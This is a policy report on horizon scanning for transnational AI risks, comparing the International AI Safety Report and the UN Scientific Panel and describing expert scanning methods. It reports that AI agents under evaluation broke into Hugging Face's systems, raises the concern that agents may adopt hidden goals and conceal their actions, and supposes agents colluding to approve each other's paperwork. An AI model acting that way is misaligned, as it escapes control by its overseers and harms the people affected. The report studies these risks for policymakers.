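# Horizon scanning for transnational AI risks and its relation to international AI assessment reports

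## What horizon scanning is and when an AI risk is transnational

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that could matter but are little known or poorly documented. Governments scan for new diseases, technologies and environmental threats, mostly to gain time before a problem reaches them. General-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as large language models, is an obvious subject for scanning because its capabilities change within months, evidence about its effects takes much longer to gather, and a system built in one country can do harm in another.

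Two international assessments already inform governments about AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the United Nations has a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio's team works from published research, so a horizon scan is worth doing alongside such a report only if it picks up things that researchers have not yet written up.

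*Models of Horizon Scanning* (Cuhls, Erdmann and colleagues, 2015), written for the European Commission, defined horizon scanning as a "systematic outlook to detect early signs of potentially important developments", and the European Environment Agency uses nearly the same words. The definition covers trends, persistent problems, ideas at the margins of current thinking and "wild cards", which are improbable events with large effects. A scan may cover any field or only one, and it may look one year ahead or thirty, but it needs explicit criteria for what to keep.

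The UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* describes scanning more narrowly, as covering threats and opportunities beyond the parliamentary term, which can run to five years. For AI, that seems too late a starting point. Systems that pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine came only about three years after the launch of ChatGPT, so a scan that began five years out would have missed the whole change.

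### Forecasting, risk assessment and evidence synthesis

People often confuse horizon scanning with three related activities, and an example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a few network operators notice that AI agents from different companies have begun trading login credentials with one another. A scanner records the observation, asks what it might be the start of, and looks for similar cases.

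Forecasting needs a more specific question than horizon scanning does. A forecast, in the strict sense, gives a probability for a stated event, for example a 10% chance that credential trading between agents causes a breach costing over $100 million before 2029. Someone has to think of the event before anyone can estimate its probability, and scanning supplies candidate events.

Risk assessment measures the size of a known risk. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda that more than 100 conference participants discussed, describe its goal as understanding the severity and likelihood of a potential harm. That works badly for harms to which nobody can yet assign a likelihood. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging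 risks more than two years away, and also those it rates as less likely than once in 100,000 years. They recall too that pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the resulting plans did not anticipate the symptomless transmission that defined COVID-19. The country had ranked the right kind of disaster and prepared for the wrong version of it. (Whether a scan would have done better is another matter; the example shows only what a ranking can miss.)

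Evidence synthesis establishes what published studies show. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) drew on evidence published before December 2025 and noted the gaps in it. A single unreplicated anecdote about AI agents and credentials should carry little weight in a synthesis, but it may be the most valuable item a horizon scanner finds that month.

These activities overlap more in practice than their definitions suggest. Bengio and colleagues list forecasting and scenario planning among the methods for identifying risks, which comes before analysing how large those risks are. A scan should produce a reasoned list of things to look into, and readers should not treat it as a set of probabilities or findings.

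### Weak signals, false alarms and missed risks

Horizon scanning relies on weak signals, which are early, ambiguous pieces of evidence that a new development may be under way. Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* why such evidence is hard to use. Most data contain errors and random variation, so a single odd item rarely justifies an alarm, and a very striking one makes people doubt the data. Analysts then look for supporting evidence, which may be just as ambiguous. Often the question is settled only after so much evidence has accumulated that the signal is no longer weak.

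Policy Horizons Canada (2018), the Canadian government's foresight unit, tells its analysts to look beyond their organisation's usual concerns because most surprises come from outside them. A wider search also brings in more noise, so the team has to decide how strictly to filter.

Suppose a team collects 1,000 signals, of which 10 point to real risks. A loose filter that keeps 80% of the real signals and 10% of the noise passes 8 real signals and 99 false ones. A strict filter that keeps 50% of the real signals and 2% of the noise passes 5 real signals and about 20 false ones. The loose filter catches 3 more risks but raises 79 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile if missing a risk is more than about 26 times as bad as checking a false alarm. A possible pandemic easily meets that condition, but a minor product fault probably doesn't.

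The calculation slightly overstates the case for the loose filter, because it assumes that every false alarm does equally little harm. Officials who receive 107 warnings, 99 of them false, will stop reading them. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) met a version of this problem in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, when they tested ten incidents against eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. Psychological harm from chatbots is ongoing in many countries, so it always meets the cross-border criteria. Counting it as a trigger would produce a constant alarm, but excluding it would mean overlooking a serious harm. They propose watching for an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of the harm.

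In the same exercise, the criteria excluded an alleged ricin plot that Gomez and colleagues had classed as a near miss, although one of the eight criteria covers near misses. Excluding it may be right for a body that coordinates emergency responses, but a horizon scan should probably keep it.

New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet warns that scanners' cognitive biases can keep important information off the list before they apply any filter. Automating the search doesn't solve this, because software also finds patterns in noise. *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (2026) advises presenting machine-found signals as hypotheses for experts to contest.

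### A test for transnational risk

A scan of *transnational* AI risks also needs a rule for which risks count as transnational. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a study of liability, Tran (2026) counts an AI harm as cross-border if its impacts, scale or causal chain extend beyond one state. That definition suits questions of liability, but it would include almost every AI risk in a scan. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a count in which developers in the United States made 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and developers in China made another 24.2%. In nearly every other country, the causal chain behind an AI harm is therefore likely to extend abroad.

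An AI risk is transnational here if its cause, harm and remedy span more than one country and no single state could reduce the risk to a tolerable level with its own powers. If all three lie in the same country, the risk is domestic. A risk that spans several countries does not qualify if one state could manage it alone.

| Case | Cause | Harm | Remedy | Transnational? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent hosted abroad attacks a hospital network | Host country, perhaps also the operator's | Victim's country | Partly at home, mostly in the host country | Yes |
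| Someone designs a pathogen with AI help | Possibly a single country | Potentially every country | Developers, laboratories and health services in many countries | Yes |
| A local hiring tool is biased | Usually one country | The same country | The same country | No, but borderline if the bias comes from a foreign model |
| A model that many countries depend on fails | Developer's country | Every dependent country | Developer and its home government | Yes |

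The cyberattack counts as transnational mainly because the victim's government cannot remedy it alone. It can patch and disconnect machines on its own soil, but it cannot seize a foreign server or question the person who rents it. Gomez and colleagues use a similar criterion, whether containment needs international coordination, and their procedure escalated an AI-assisted espionage operation by a state-sponsored group. The attack technique does not affect the classification. If the same agent attacked the same hospital from a server in the next town, where its operator also lived, the police could deal with it.

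The pathogen meets the test for a transnational risk because infection crosses borders even if the designer, the model and the laboratory are all in one country. A poison made with AI help and used in one city might well fail the test. For the pathogen, the test has to apply to a harm that has not yet happened. Gomez and colleagues argue for alerts before confirmed harm when three conditions are all met: the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible damage is likely without action, and nobody can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. They base this on the World Health Organization's rule that a state must report even a single case of smallpox. It is much less certain how much AI would contribute. Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to assess how far material obstacles still hold back people who want such weapons.

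In its simplest form, the hiring tool is not a transnational risk, because the employer using software that marks down women and the applicants are in the same country, and the national regulator can order the employer to stop. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) used another method and reached a compatible result. They judged nine policy areas by cross-border side effects, the scope for firms to move to laxer jurisdictions, uneven capacity between governments, and the need for compatible rules. They found strong benefits from international action on model evaluations and incident monitoring, and lower or mixed benefits for bias mitigation.

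Suppose the vendor built the tool on a foreign model and the bias came from that model. Tran discusses a similar case, in which a Southeast Asian firm builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. The local firm's liability is relatively clear, but the upstream developer's is unsettled. Under the test proposed here, the hiring tool is still not a transnational risk, because the regulator can take it off the market without anyone's help. It starts to qualify when vendors in many countries inherit the same bias and only the developer can correct it at the source, or when a government has no means of detecting the bias. The problem is then a failure of a shared model. It would be sensible to leave the single tool to the national regulator and scan for the same pattern elsewhere.

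Risks from shared models count as transnational because harm spreads wherever a model is used, while only the developer can fix it. The chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak of one incident, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. A commentator at Just Security, an online forum on law and security, called this an easy case because no country legally protects child sexual abuse material, but judged that the global response still failed. A state can block a faulty image generator, which is at least a partial remedy. But blocking a model used in the country's banks and hospitals would cause much of the damage that the government wants to prevent.

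Governments may still answer the three questions differently. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) identifies weak agreement on how to perceive AI risks as an obstacle and proposes an international classification, citing the scale for nuclear and radiological events as the precedent. There is currently no common scale for settling disputed cases, so a scanning team should write down its answers for each risk and let others challenge them.

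### The evidence dilemma

Waiting for good studies instead of scanning for risks is unattractive because of what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If policymakers act early on thin evidence, they may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful. If they wait for conclusive evidence, it may come after the damage. Several AI companies faced a small version of this choice in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, although nobody had shown that the danger was real.

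Scanning does not remove the dilemma, because a weak signal is thin evidence. But it can give a government more time to use options between a ban and doing nothing, such as commissioning a study, asking developers for data or checking who would have the legal power to respond.

Mengesha and colleagues are sceptical of plans that rely on spotting and ranking threats in advance. They want governments to build capabilities that are useful across many possible futures. This is a serious alternative, but it has had little testing so far. Their pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and they treat the resulting ranking as tentative. Their approach also still requires scanning, because they want governments to revisit their plans whenever conditions cross agreed signposts, and somebody has to choose and watch those signposts.

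### The order of a foresight exercise

Horizon scanning is usually the first part of a larger foresight process. Cuhls (2020), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, defines foresight as "the systematic debate of complex futures" and describes a cycle that experts drew up for the European Commission: gather intelligence, make sense of it, select priorities, and implement. Miles and colleagues divide the scanning part into smaller steps. Combined, these accounts give six steps, usually in this order: scope, collect signals, filter, explore futures, identify responses, and hand over to decision-makers.

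Setting the scope means choosing the subject, the time horizon and the criteria, which here include the test for transnational risk. Cuhls and colleagues advise involving the eventual users at this stage so that the search meets an actual need. The team then collects signals from research, news, patents, social media or experts, and uses surveys to create data where none exist. Next, it filters the signals, relying largely on human judgement about which are credible, new and important enough to keep. Analysts at Policy Horizons Canada combine related signals into one-page "insights" that describe a change and why it could be significant.

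The team uses some of those insights to explore possible futures, often through scenarios, which are consistent accounts of what could happen rather than predictions. It then identifies responses, ideally listing the available options before judging them (solution scanning). Cuhls observes that in practice most exercises skip parts of this cycle, and she concedes that no evidence directly links its use to success. Much of this advice comes from a 2015 study by Cuhls and colleagues, who chose cases with a reputation for success and acknowledge the resulting bias.

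Much horizon-scanning work is wasted when the findings are handed over to officials. Cuhls and colleagues found that bare data and machine-generated results are hard to interpret and often go unused. They recommend explicitly assigning someone as a broker to present the findings in plain language to officials who can act on them, while a decision is still open.

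## International assessments and summits: what they cover and what they leave out

The two international assessments of AI reach officials more easily than most horizon scans do, because governments asked for them and discuss them at regular meetings. In return, the writers accept limits on what they may include, and horizon scans are most useful for covering what those limits exclude.

### How a synthesis of published evidence works

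Both assessments synthesise published studies, without new experiments or data collection. Their writers agree on a scope, gather the studies, judge how far to trust each one, and describe what the studies jointly support and where evidence is lacking. This gives ministers a judgement about the weight of evidence, which they cannot get from any single paper.

In its preliminary report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) compares two findings from research on young workers. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% in relative terms. In Denmark, the effects on employment, hours and wages were close to zero. A government that knew only the American finding might prepare for mass youth unemployment, or do nothing if it knew only the Danish one. The Panel concludes that the same technology can have different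 results under different institutions. Two countries are limited evidence for that conclusion, but comparing them is a better starting point than using either study alone.

A synthesis can also show what experts disagree about. Published estimates of AI's economic effects range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a full-automation scenario in which output rises tenfold and real wages fall sharply. The Panel points to a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters who disagreed mainly about how labour markets would absorb the technology, rather than about how capable AI would become. Most of their disagreement remained even when they considered the same scenario for AI progress.

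But the method is slow, because researchers take months to run and publish a study, and the writers of a synthesis take months more to read, draft and revise. For example, the Panel reported that on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents outperformed human researchers at tasks of up to two hours but did worse at eight-hour ones. Capabilities had improved since those results came out, so the Panel told readers to treat them as a lower bound.

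The first full International AI Safety Report included evidence only up to 5 December 2024, and the second full edition appeared in February 2026. The newest evidence in the first edition was about 14 months old by the time the second replaced it. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length would double between 2 and 3.5 times in 14 months, so the latest systems could have handled tasks 4 to 11 times as long as those the first edition covered. This overstates the problem somewhat, because Bengio's team issued two shorter updates in October and November 2025, and because task length is not a measure of risk. Still, a reader who relied on the full edition alone would have had a badly outdated picture of what AI agents could do.

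A synthesis also has the same gaps as the literature it draws on. The Panel warns that evidence on the effects of AI comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings, and that economic studies focus more on large firms and formal work. Policy based on that evidence may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

The Panel's preliminary report also contains ordinary mistakes, which are more likely when people write quickly. The body states that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary gives the figure as "over 60%", changes the comparison year to 1945, and omits the restriction to the United States. This particular number matters little, but ministers mostly read summaries, so their staff should trace any figure they plan to use back to the original study.

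### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, and the UK government released the first full edition in January 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Planning for the second edition started in February 2025, and it came out in February 2026, in time for the summit in India.

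Bengio and colleagues describe several rounds of review. More than 30 people write the text, including two lead writers and a lead for each chapter, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the result. Under the principles in the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*, the writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree.

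The government nominees give only technical feedback. The writers have full discretion over the content, so no government can veto a sentence. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)'s summaries for policymakers line by line. Bengio's arrangement is faster and keeps diplomats from bargaining over findings, but no government has to endorse the finished text.

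The nominating countries include China, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. Bengio and colleagues do not list the United States among them, although most leading developers are based there and many of the writers and advisers work at American universities. Industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their staff know the systems best but also have an interest in how the report describes them, which is a good reason to leave the final decision to the writers.

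The second edition covers the "emerging risks" of general-purpose AI, which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In horizon scanning, "emerging" usually means little known, but here it does not. Some of these risks have already caused documented harm, while others are uncertain but could be severe. The chapters deal with:

- criminal use of AI-generated content
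- influence and manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- unreliable systems
- loss of control
- labour markets
- human autonomy

Specialists have studied all eight for years. Partly to complement the UN Panel's work, the report omits bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered.

The writers consider it plausible that AI progress through 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. They draw on scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

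About a third of the report's main text covers risk management, including safeguards, monitoring, open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and ways to make societies more resilient. It describes the options available to governments and how well they have worked so far, but makes no specific policy recommendations.

### The UN Scientific Panel

A temporary advisory body to the Secretary-General proposed the UN Panel in 2024, and member states committed to creating it that September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly established the Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. An open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

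The Panel's members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality. They must disclose potential conflicts of interest. UN staff support the Panel but do not direct its scientific work, and its findings do not need UN approval.

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the Panel's members elected as co-chairs Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Two other Panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on the second International AI Safety Report, which the Panel cites on several central points, including the evidence dilemma. This overlap is not improper, and it probably helps the two teams avoid contradicting each other unnecessarily. But it means that agreement between their reports does not amount to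 two independent confirmations.

The Panel's mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research, not to conduct new studies. The resolution also limits it to the non-military domain, which excludes autonomous weapons. The members also treat the malicious use of chemical and biological technology as outside their mandate where it concerns the military.

The members had about three months to write the preliminary report, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They present it as a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. Its findings fall into seven domains:

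- AI science, advances and trajectories
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

This breadth leaves little room for detail. The Panel covers all seven domains, along with the background and evidence gaps, in about 40 pages, while Bengio and colleagues use more than 130 for a much narrower subject. But the Panel includes matters that the other report leaves out. For example, it notes that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Most governments also lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, even though their citizens use them.

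*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, a commentary in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, calls for the Panel to publish its methodology: how it assesses evidence, selects priorities and makes decisions when members disagree. It also favours itemised disclosure of each member's interests and cites the IPCC, where a standing committee reviews such disclosures. For anyone planning a horizon scan, the missing methodology is the bigger problem, because if a risk does not appear in the preliminary report, an outsider cannot tell whether the members found the evidence weak, could not agree, ran out of time or did not consider it.

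#### A brief between annual reports

The Panel may also issue thematic briefs between its annual reports, and an incident soon gave it a reason to do so. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July 2026. The attack began ten days after the Panel released its preliminary report, and the Panel published a brief on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack.

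In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio names three conditions that researchers had long associated with losing control of an AI system: it has a goal its developers did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and nothing in its surroundings prevents it from doing so. He argues that all three came together in this case, outside a laboratory. The Panel's default interpretation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities. Its graver concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, sees recent security incidents as mainly engineering failures and not as evidence of existential risk, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international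 body to oversee advanced AI*.

The Panel handled this disagreement sensibly by separating what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as a reason to think the systems will stay controllable.

By the time the Panel responded, OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had already published detailed investigations of the event, both on 26 August. Ten weeks is quick for a committee of 40, but a horizon scan would have to pick up such a development much earlier.

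### The summits and dialogues that use the assessments

The assessments feed into two series of meetings: the summits that started at Bletchley and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in the same resolution as the Panel. The UN and Barbados added a special summit in November 2026.

| Meeting | Date | Newest assessment at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | November 2023 | None; governments asked for one |
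| Seoul summit | May 2024 | Interim version of the International AI Safety Report, May 2024 |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | First full edition, January 2025 |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | Second full edition, February 2026 |
| Global Dialogue, Geneva | 6–7 July 2026 | UN Panel's preliminary report, July 2026 |
| Special Summit on AI Safety, Bridgetown | November 2026 | UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach, September 2026 |
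| Global Dialogue, New York | May 2027 | UN Panel's next annual report (due) |

The writers clearly time their reports for the meetings, which leaves delegations little time to read them. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) dates the release of the Panel's report to 1 July. The Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, so a government had five days to study the findings, brief its delegation and decide what it wanted. That is probably enough time for a large foreign ministry but not for a small one, which is the kind of reader the Panel most wants to help.

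The Global Dialogue brings UN member states together with companies, academics and civil society, but it has no power to regulate or enforce. Ambassadors Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador co-chaired the Geneva session. According to Tammsaar, whom Kawamori quotes in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, many governments wanted such a forum because frontier developers are concentrated in two countries, which leaves the others "with a lot of questions".

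The Bridgetown summit was not planned as part of the regular cycle. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, explained its origin to Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. Incidents in which AI models hacked into websites had alarmed governments, and 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026, up from close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. Gill also stressed that any AI system, not only frontier models, can do harm where people deploy it without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions.

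The organisers did not intend to negotiate rules at Bridgetown, but Secretary-General António Guterres used the meeting to call on member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk within the next year, with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). At the close of the summit, he made the more modest request that governments begin discussions, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will inherit the proposal.

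If governments follow the one-year timetable, they will need evidence by the autumn of 2027. The Panel has announced on its *Preliminary Report* page that its next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, about halfway through the timetable. Switzerland also plans to host the next summit in the Bletchley series in Geneva in 2027. Between these dates, governments will have to rely on thematic briefs and whatever other sources they have. They can call a meeting in less time than either team needs for a full report, as they did in Bridgetown.

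### The two assessments side by side

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Request from governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain |
| Authors | Bengio as chair and a team of more than 30; government nominees comment on the draft | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints for three years |
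| Frequency | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between | Annual report, plus thematic briefs when the members see a need |
| Evidence cut-off | 5 December 2024 for the first edition; work published before December 2025 for the second | Best available evidence at publication; the July 2026 report cites data from as late as 28 May |
| Future risks | Scenarios and forecasts up to 2030 | Short-, medium- and long-term trajectories |
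| Policy | No specific recommendations | Policy-relevant but not prescriptive |

Bengio and colleagues give a date, 2030, and use forecasts that someone can check later. The Panel considers it possible that networks of AI agents will work together in the medium term, and that agents will organise and improve themselves in the long term. It gives no years or probabilities for these stages, so nobody will be able to establish whether it was right. This may be because the Panel wrote in three months and by consensus, and 40 people can agree on "long-term" much more easily than on a year.

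The contrast on policy is smaller than it looks, and neither case fully separates assessment from recommendation. The Panel writes that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, and it describes a UN-based platform as a promising option for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists. A reader could fairly call both statements recommendations. But the Panel does not say what the incentives should be or who should pay for the platform, which are the questions governments usually disagree on.

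Members remain free to take positions elsewhere. In a letter on 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a registry of serious incidents. CNA reported that Bengio and Hinton both signed. The letter makes the kind of proposal that Bengio's two assessments are not allowed to make. His signature may make a government that dislikes the letter more suspicious of the assessments, even though other people wrote most of their text.

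### What the rules exclude

#### Unpublished signals

If a few network operators notice AI agents trading login credentials and tell only their colleagues, neither team has anything to cite. The Panel may consult outside experts informally, so its members could well hear about such a case, but they would need published work to present it as a finding.

AI companies probably hold the most important unpublished evidence. The Panel reports that developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. The Hugging Face breach became the subject of a UN brief because the companies involved disclosed it. If they had not, the Panel could not have analysed the breach, although it would have been just as dangerous.

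Other signals go unpublished because no researcher is nearby. The Panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money platforms and local languages. Safeguards designed around English may not detect it. Local bank staff and police officers would notice such a scam long before it appeared in an academic journal, and it could spread across several borders in the meantime.

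#### Speculative risks without a literature

Neither team excludes a risk just because it is speculative. Both assessments cover severe loss of control at some length, although it has not happened, because researchers have written about it for more than a decade. The Panel cites a 2015 paper on corrigibility, meaning whether an AI system will let people correct it or shut it down. Inclusion depends on whether anyone has published on a risk, which is only loosely related to how likely or serious the risk is.

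Risks from interactions between several AI agents show how published research can bring a subject into an assessment. The Panel warns that such agents may fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude, and cites a 2025 research paper that set out these possibilities. It also considers the risks poorly understood. Suppose that several small countries run customs and tax collection on agents from the same foreign supplier, and that the agents gradually learn to approve one another's paperwork without proper checks. A horizon scanner could list that possibility for investigation immediately. If no one had studied it, a synthesis of existing research could only mention multi-agent risks in general.

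The United Nations nevertheless describes the Panel as an "early-warning system". Most governments have no staff who follow AI research, so the Panel can tell them about a danger years before they would have noticed it themselves, but only if researchers have already noticed it. The Panel's list of evidence gaps has a similar limit. It includes the malicious use of biological technology by non-state actors and the full effects of the global AI supply chain. Both merit further research, but the members already know that they cannot answer these questions, and a horizon scan also has to look for questions that nobody has listed.

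#### Policy choices

Both teams describe policy options and review the evidence on them, but leave the choice to governments. This rule makes sense because choosing between, for example, mandatory testing and faster access to new medical tools involves values as well as facts, and because governments might withdraw their support if they expected a verdict against them.

Less obviously, the rule means that an assessment gives a government almost no help in deciding what to do first when the evidence is thin. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found little evidence on how well any of them work in practice. A synthesis offers even less on responses that nobody has tried yet, because they have no track record.

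## Expert scans for little-known issues, and their track record

William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at the University of Cambridge, organises horizon scans by asking specialists what they and their colleagues have noticed. The scans can therefore include unpublished issues, which neither assessment can cite. His group has looked for little-known conservation issues every year since 2009. Experts in biological engineering have since used much the same procedure. Their scans are the closest precedent for AI because they also deal with a fast-moving technology whose risks cross borders.

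Sutherland started horizon scanning after biofuels took conservationists by surprise. President George W. Bush announced a biofuels programme in his 2006 State of the Union address, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the environmental harm, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland and Ockendon think conservationists could have seen the problem coming if anyone had been looking for it (*Conservation issues on the horizon*).

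### How Sutherland's scan works

About 25 experts from around the world take part in each scan, which lasts several months (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024, *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*). The experts read papers, reports and websites, attend conferences and ask people they know. Each then sends a facilitator short summaries of two to five issues that seem new, plausible and potentially important for conservation worldwide. The facilitator circulates all the summaries without the experts' names.

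A small panel can draw on the knowledge of many more people by asking colleagues. The 20 core participants in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* drew on ideas from at least 369 people and put forward 81 issues. For *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators* (2026), 18 experts also searched podcasts and online communities. A network engineer who has seen AI agents trading login credentials could get the observation into a scan by mentioning it to a panel member.

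Participants have to describe issues at a similar level of detail, because broad topics otherwise score higher than specific ones. For *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017), Wintle, Boehm and colleagues told their panel that research with both beneficial and harmful uses was too broad a topic, and that a single symposium on pausing some of that research was too narrow. The changing regulation of gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities, was about right. By the same standard, "cyberattacks" would be too broad for an AI scan.

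Each participant then privately scores every issue, usually from 1 to 1,000, based on both how little known it is and how large its effects are likely to be. In the 2014 scan, a well-known issue such as climate change was supposed to score 1 however serious it was, and only a poorly known issue with probable large effects could score 1,000. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland report that participants nevertheless drift towards important subjects they already know. One remedy is to ask all participants whether they had heard of each issue before, and to drop the familiar ones.

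The best-scoring issues go onto a shortlist about twice as long as the final list. Each participant researches around five of them, never one they proposed, so that at least two or three people check every issue. They look for evidence for and against each one. The organisers usually assign issues to people who are not specialists in the subject, because non-specialists should have fewer preconceptions and the specialists will share what they know at the workshop anyway.

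At the workshop, the group discusses the shortlisted issues one by one without learning who proposed them. Participants often ask whether an issue is new or an old one under another name. They then score the issues privately a second time, and the 15 highest-scoring issues appear in the journal *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*. Sutherland and Ockendon put the annual budget at only £9,000, which presumably excludes the participants' time.

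### The IDEA protocol

IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a recent version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Researchers designed IDEA for questions that require experts to estimate an uncertain number, such as how many animals a habitat supports.

Expertise is a weak protection against poor judgement on such questions. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) note that people commonly anchor on irrelevant information, rely on events that come easily to mind, look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and are overconfident in their own judgement. In many fields, years of experience and a good reputation do not correlate with good judgement under uncertainty. Each step of the protocol targets some of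 these errors, or the social pressures that arise when experts meet.

| Step | What happens | What it is meant to reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Each expert researches the question and gives a private first answer | Anchoring on a colleague's answer; reliance on whatever comes to mind |
| Discuss | The group compares answers and evidence, and settles what the question means | One-sided use of evidence; misunderstandings over wording |
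| Estimate | Each expert privately gives a second answer, with a lower and an upper bound | Pressure to agree; overconfidence |
| Aggregate | The organisers combine the answers mathematically | Dominance by senior or forceful members; forced consensus |

When Hemming and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol, the pooled answers almost always beat those of individuals. A second round, held after feedback, cleared up ambiguous wording and improved the answers further. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) cites early studies in which IDEA also did well against prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes.

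This evidence supports horizon scans only indirectly. Researchers can eventually count the animals or repeat an experiment, but they have no correct value to compare with a score of 640 for an issue's "suitability". Kemp and colleagues also left out the protocol's lower and upper bounds, which *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes as a way to reduce overconfidence. They considered asking for uncertainty estimates but decided against it, because experts judge their own uncertainty badly and the question might encourage overconfidence. They may be right, but this leaves their scan with little protection against overconfidence beyond the discussion itself.

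### A worked example

The people, risks and numbers in this example are invented. Four experts score five possible AI risks, and the organisers want a final list of two. The table gives each expert's score for each risk, with that expert's ranking of the risk in brackets.

| First scoring | Amina | Bruno | Chen | Dara | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake videos of politicians before elections | 800 (2) | 700 (1) | 550 (2) | 900 (1) | 1.5 |
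| AI agents trading login credentials | 900 (1) | 400 (3) | 540 (3) | 700 (2) | 2.25 |
| Mobile-money scams in languages that safeguards miss | 600 (3) | 650 (2) | 560 (1) | 300 (5) | 2.75 |
| Foreign hospitals still using copies of a withdrawn medical chatbot | 500 (4) | 300 (4) | 530 (4) | 600 (3) | 3.75 |
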